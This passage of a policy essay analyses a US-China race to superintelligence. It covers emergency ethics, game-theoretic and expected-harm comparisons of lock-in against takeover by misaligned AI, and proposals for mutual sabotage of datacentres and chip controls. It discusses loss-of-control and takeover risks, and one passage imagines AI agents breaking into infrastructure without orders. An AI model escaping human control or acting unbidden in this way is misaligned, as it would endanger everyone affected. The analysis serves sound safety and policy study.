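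The CCP's leaders might simply be afraid of losing power. Walzer's doctrine does not cover that fear, because he thinks a community can survive losing its form of government. Their strongest claim would be on behalf of 1.4 billion Chinese people, who would have no vote in the country that dominated them.

Waldron reads Walzer as thinking aloud about what happens, and what ought to happen, when very high stakes break down the conditions that make restraint workable. He does not take Walzer to be proposing a change to the laws of war. On this reading, Chinese leaders' beliefs matter even if they are false. If they thought the United States was about to gain permanent control, they might abandon restraint, and Americans would suffer the consequences whether or not China was entitled to act.

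### What Chinese officials and scholars say

Chinese officials often object to American power over technology, usually because they see it as containment or monopoly. In March 2023 Xi said that Western countries led by the United States were containing, encircling and suppressing China. In July 2025 the premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

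Chinese officials were more conciliatory in the autumn of 2026. On 13 November the foreign minister, Wang Yi, told American visitors to Beijing that China would not become another United States, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). He called for more cooperation on AI and complained that people treat too many subjects as security questions. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, wants the United Nations to play a central role in governing AI, which would presumably dilute American influence.

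When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that the two countries should make sure AI always remains under human control. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) also reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed new American limits on remote access to advanced chips. He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization, said the United States needed to take concrete steps to address the friction it had introduced. In May, Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University, had suggested that the two governments keep chip disputes out of their AI talks, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

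None of these statements describes American dominance as permanent or as an emergency. They are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think in private, since governments seldom state their worst fears publicly. Chinese leaders may also expect to catch up. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, as saying that China is close enough to believe it can. If he is right, Chinese leaders might start to see an emergency only if the American lead became much larger. Amodei wants a larger lead so that democracies can slow down, but a larger lead could convince Chinese leaders that they were running out of time to catch up.

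### A worse disaster

In "Emergency Ethics", Walzer says that a government's measures in a supreme emergency must not bring about an even worse disaster. His only example of such a disaster is the destruction of humanity. This condition hardly mattered when Britain was bombing German cities, because no number of bombers could have destroyed humanity. It matters more for a crash AI programme, which might destroy humanity if it produced misaligned AI.

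Some physicists working on the atomic bomb wondered whether it might ignite the atmosphere. *The Manhattan Trap* quotes Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, as saying it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, say that Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and that calculations put the real risk below this. They fear that officials in an AI race would tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. Even a 10 per cent risk would be more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

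Someone could reply that Compton had the wrong preference, especially if slavery under the Nazis could never have ended. But a takeover by misaligned AI could be just as permanent as a rival's tyranny. Permanence makes both disasters worse, so a government cannot decide which one to risk on that basis alone.

The proviso also requires careful judgement when a government is least capable of it. Officials who believe they face eternal tyranny may not judge the risks of their own remedy fairly.

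### How racing could defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman begin *The Manhattan Trap* with the assumptions of people who want to race. They suppose that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They argue that under these assumptions a race would be extremely dangerous.

If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, as Aschenbrenner expects, a country whose rival was about to build it would have a strong reason to attack first. It might hope that a cyberattack or a limited strike on datacentres would not lead to nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways the leading country could avoid this danger. Its rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no need to race. The leading country might keep its project secret, but huge datacentres are hard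 to hide. Or the rival might think it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety work.

Better security creates a similar problem, because a rival that can't keep up by stealing the leader's research has more reason to attack.

The same assumptions make losing control of AI more likely. For a lead to be decisive, AI would probably have to improve very quickly, because otherwise other countries would have time to copy the leader or interfere. That speed would leave researchers little time to replace control methods that had worked only on weaker systems. An AI that could defeat every army in the world would also be the worst one to lose control of. Even if people kept control of it, the project would threaten democracy at home, as Katzke and Futerman also argue.

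The argument works best against people who are confident that a lead would be decisive. Anyone who expects a lead to bring only a large but temporary advantage can reject the argument's assumptions, but would also have much less reason to fear that the rival's rule would be permanent.

Katzke and Futerman think governments face a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, and not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the probability that the other country holds back, the expected payoff is 10*p* for holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) for racing. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, so an agreement could work even if the two countries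 did not trust each other much.

But this depends heavily on how much a country gains by racing alone. If it got 9 instead of 2, it would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that the other side would hold back for holding back to be the better choice. If it got 12, it would do better by racing whatever the other side did, which would make the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman choose a low number because they think the winner would face war, loss of control or the end of its own democracy. Aschenbrenner, who thinks an American victory could turn out well, would presumably choose a higher one.

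Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic about checking whether countries keep an agreement. They expect a superintelligence project to need datacentres that satellites could see, and to be easy to distinguish from most civilian AI. But the companies trying to build superintelligence also sell AI to the public, and they can use similar chips for both. Katzke and Futerman admit that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power.

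In one example, a state that cared only about its own survival would still go ahead. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence instead. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control, it will accept the 10 per cent risk and build.

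For humanity as a whole, the choice looks different if extinction would be worse than Chinese rule. Suppose China, like the United States, would have a 10 per cent chance of losing control. If the United States held back, the chance of a loss of control would be 2 per cent and the chance of Chinese dominance 18 per cent. Going ahead would be better only if Chinese dominance were at least 44 per cent as bad as a loss of control. This calculation leaves out any harm an American winner might do.

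### Comparing three kinds of lock-in

The last premise of the emergency argument is that the measures would prevent the rival's permanent rule without causing something as bad. To test this premise, a government would have to compare the rival's lock-in with lock-in by its own side and with a takeover by misaligned AI. The figures below are invented, only to illustrate the comparison.

| Outcome (invented figures) | No crash programme | Crash programme | Safer crash programme |
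|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-in by the rival | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| Lock-in by one's own side | 3% | 6% | 6% |
| Takeover by misaligned AI | 5% | 9% | 6% |
| Any of these | 14% | 17% | 14% |

Suppose that lock-in by the rival and a takeover by misaligned AI each count as a harm of 1, and lock-in by one's own side counts as *x*. Without the programme, the expected harm is 6 + 5 + 3*x*, or 11 + 3*x*. With it, the expected harm is 2 + 9 + 6*x*, or 11 + 6*x*. The two totals are equal only if *x* is zero, meaning that permanent rule by one's own side would do no harm.

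With the safer programme, the expected harm is 8 + 6*x*, which is less than 11 + 3*x* whenever *x* is below 1. The programme therefore reduces expected harm if lock-in by one's own side is at all less bad than lock-in by the rival. If it were half as bad, the programme would reduce expected harm as long as it raised the chance of a takeover by less than 2.5 percentage points, but nobody can estimate that chance so precisely.

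These figures also assume that the rival does not respond. If the rival started its own crash programme, its chance of lock-in might fall only from 6 to 5 per cent, while the chance of a takeover still rose to 9 per cent. The original programme would then do more harm than good even if *x* were zero. The table also leaves out the risk of war, which would count further against the programme.

But the answer could change if the rival were more likely to achieve lock-in. If the programme cut that chance from 30 to 10 per cent, it would be worthwhile on the original figures for the other two outcomes, even if lock-in by one's own side were just as bad. So besides knowing that the rival's rule would be permanent, a government has to know how likely that rule is and how much its programme would reduce that likelihood.

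### Threatening to sabotage each other

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accept that both sides can claim an emergency, and they base their policy on it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They write that a rival with vastly more powerful AI would be a "severe national security emergency", and they expect a superpower to sabotage any project that threatened to give a rival such a lead. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each side would refrain from trying to dominate the world because it would expect the other to disable its AI project.

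A government could begin by spying, then secretly interfere with the training of its rival's AI so that the finished system performed badly. If that failed, it could launch an open cyberattack on a datacentre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort it could bomb the building. Hendrycks and colleagues think these measures would be hard to defend against. Building a datacentre deep underground could take three to five times as long, and hackers or disloyal employees could still damage it.

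They want governments to say in advance how they would respond to a threatening project, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a wider war. They also recommend building large datacentres far from cities and allowing inspections, which would help saboteurs spare ordinary commercial AI.

This would give a country that was falling behind an alternative to racing, because damaging a datacentre is usually easier than building one. But a missile strike on a datacentre could kill the people working there, and might lead to a war that killed many more.

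The plan also depends on each side recognising a dangerous project in time. A nuclear attack would be obvious, but a company might approach superintelligence through a series of ordinary-looking improvements. A rival might therefore act early and attack a harmless business, or wait until it was too late to stop a dangerous one. Training also goes wrong without sabotage, so a government might blame a foreign power for its own engineers' mistakes.

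The United States faced a similar decision in the early 1960s, when, as Hendrycks and colleagues mention, it seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. It did not go ahead, and China tested a bomb in 1964, but the two countries have avoided nuclear war. China was far behind the United States, however, so we can learn little from this case about how a government would react to a rival that was about to overtake everyone.

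Hendrycks and colleagues hope the standoff would give governments time to develop better ways of checking each other's projects, and they do not intend it to last for decades. Wang has since become more openly worried about AI itself. In November 2026 he wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

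### Controls that could cause lock-in

Governments could agree to control the chips that AI needs instead of threatening sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues want them to treat advanced AI chips much as they treat enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences, inspectors would check where the chips were, and the chips could disable themselves if smugglers took them to a forbidden country. These measures are mainly meant to keep AI away from terrorists and small hostile states. Limiting how powerful anyone's AI could become might require much stricter controls, because inspectors would have to know what people used the chips for.

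The comparison with uranium fails here because inspecting AI chips could be more intrusive. Uranium has two main uses, bombs and power stations, and inspectors can check a power station without knowing what anyone does with the electricity. AI chips have almost as many uses as other computer chips, so inspectors looking for forbidden work might have to examine the computing of hospitals, newspapers and opposition parties.

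Strict controls on AI meant to prevent a permanent dictatorship could help create one, because whoever ran them could spy on their opponents' work and decide who could use one of the most valuable tools in the economy. A president who wanted to stay in office forever might find these powers useful, and the danger would be greatest in a country whose democratic institutions were already weakening.

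Not every control is necessarily dangerous. Tracking where chips are is much less intrusive than monitoring what they are doing. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could examine a facility's code and report only whether the facility was breaking the rules, although they call this speculative. Legislators could also divide the inspectors' powers among several agencies and make the rules expire unless they voted to renew them. If the United States and China ran the controls jointly, neither could easily use them against the other, but together they could stop everyone else from ever catching up.

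### What governments tried in 2026

The American and Chinese governments have attempted something much more modest. In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must control decisions to fire nuclear weapons, but little more happened until Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. TAG24 reports that the two agreed to start government talks on AI.

The first round took place in September as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold another round in November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese account.

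A working channel between the two governments could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who imagines AI agents breaking into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure without anyone ordering them to. It is unclear how one government would convince the other that this was not a deliberate attack. If each were also ready to sabotage the other's AI, they would be even more likely to misread such an incident.

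The two governments would have to settle many details first. Paul Triolo, a specialist on China and technology policy, told VOA that each would need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other. 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposes a common definition of major risks, deadlines for reporting and consequences for failing to report in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), written for the Chinese news site Caixin (财新网), Gilad Abiri wants the two sides to discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

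Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that the two countries would use a dialogue there to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Afterwards he announced a different agreement between Trump and Xi, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA reports that neither government put this in a written statement, and Udinmwen writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither has explained how it would work.

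Even if both sides kept this promise, it would do little to prevent a permanent dictatorship. A ruler who personally commanded an army of obedient robots would be keeping it, because a human would be involved in the army's decisions. To prevent this, the promise would need to require the cooperation of many people, including some who could refuse him.

*Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Bessent also insisted American companies must keep their lead, which he called "our shield" against foreign AI. According to The Straits Times, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in this lead makes him more willing to talk, but considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future. If Chan is right about Trump, talks may be easiest when neither government thinks it is about to lose.

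The governments set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網). It is unclear whether the round took place as planned, what it achieved, or whether the incident channel is working yet.
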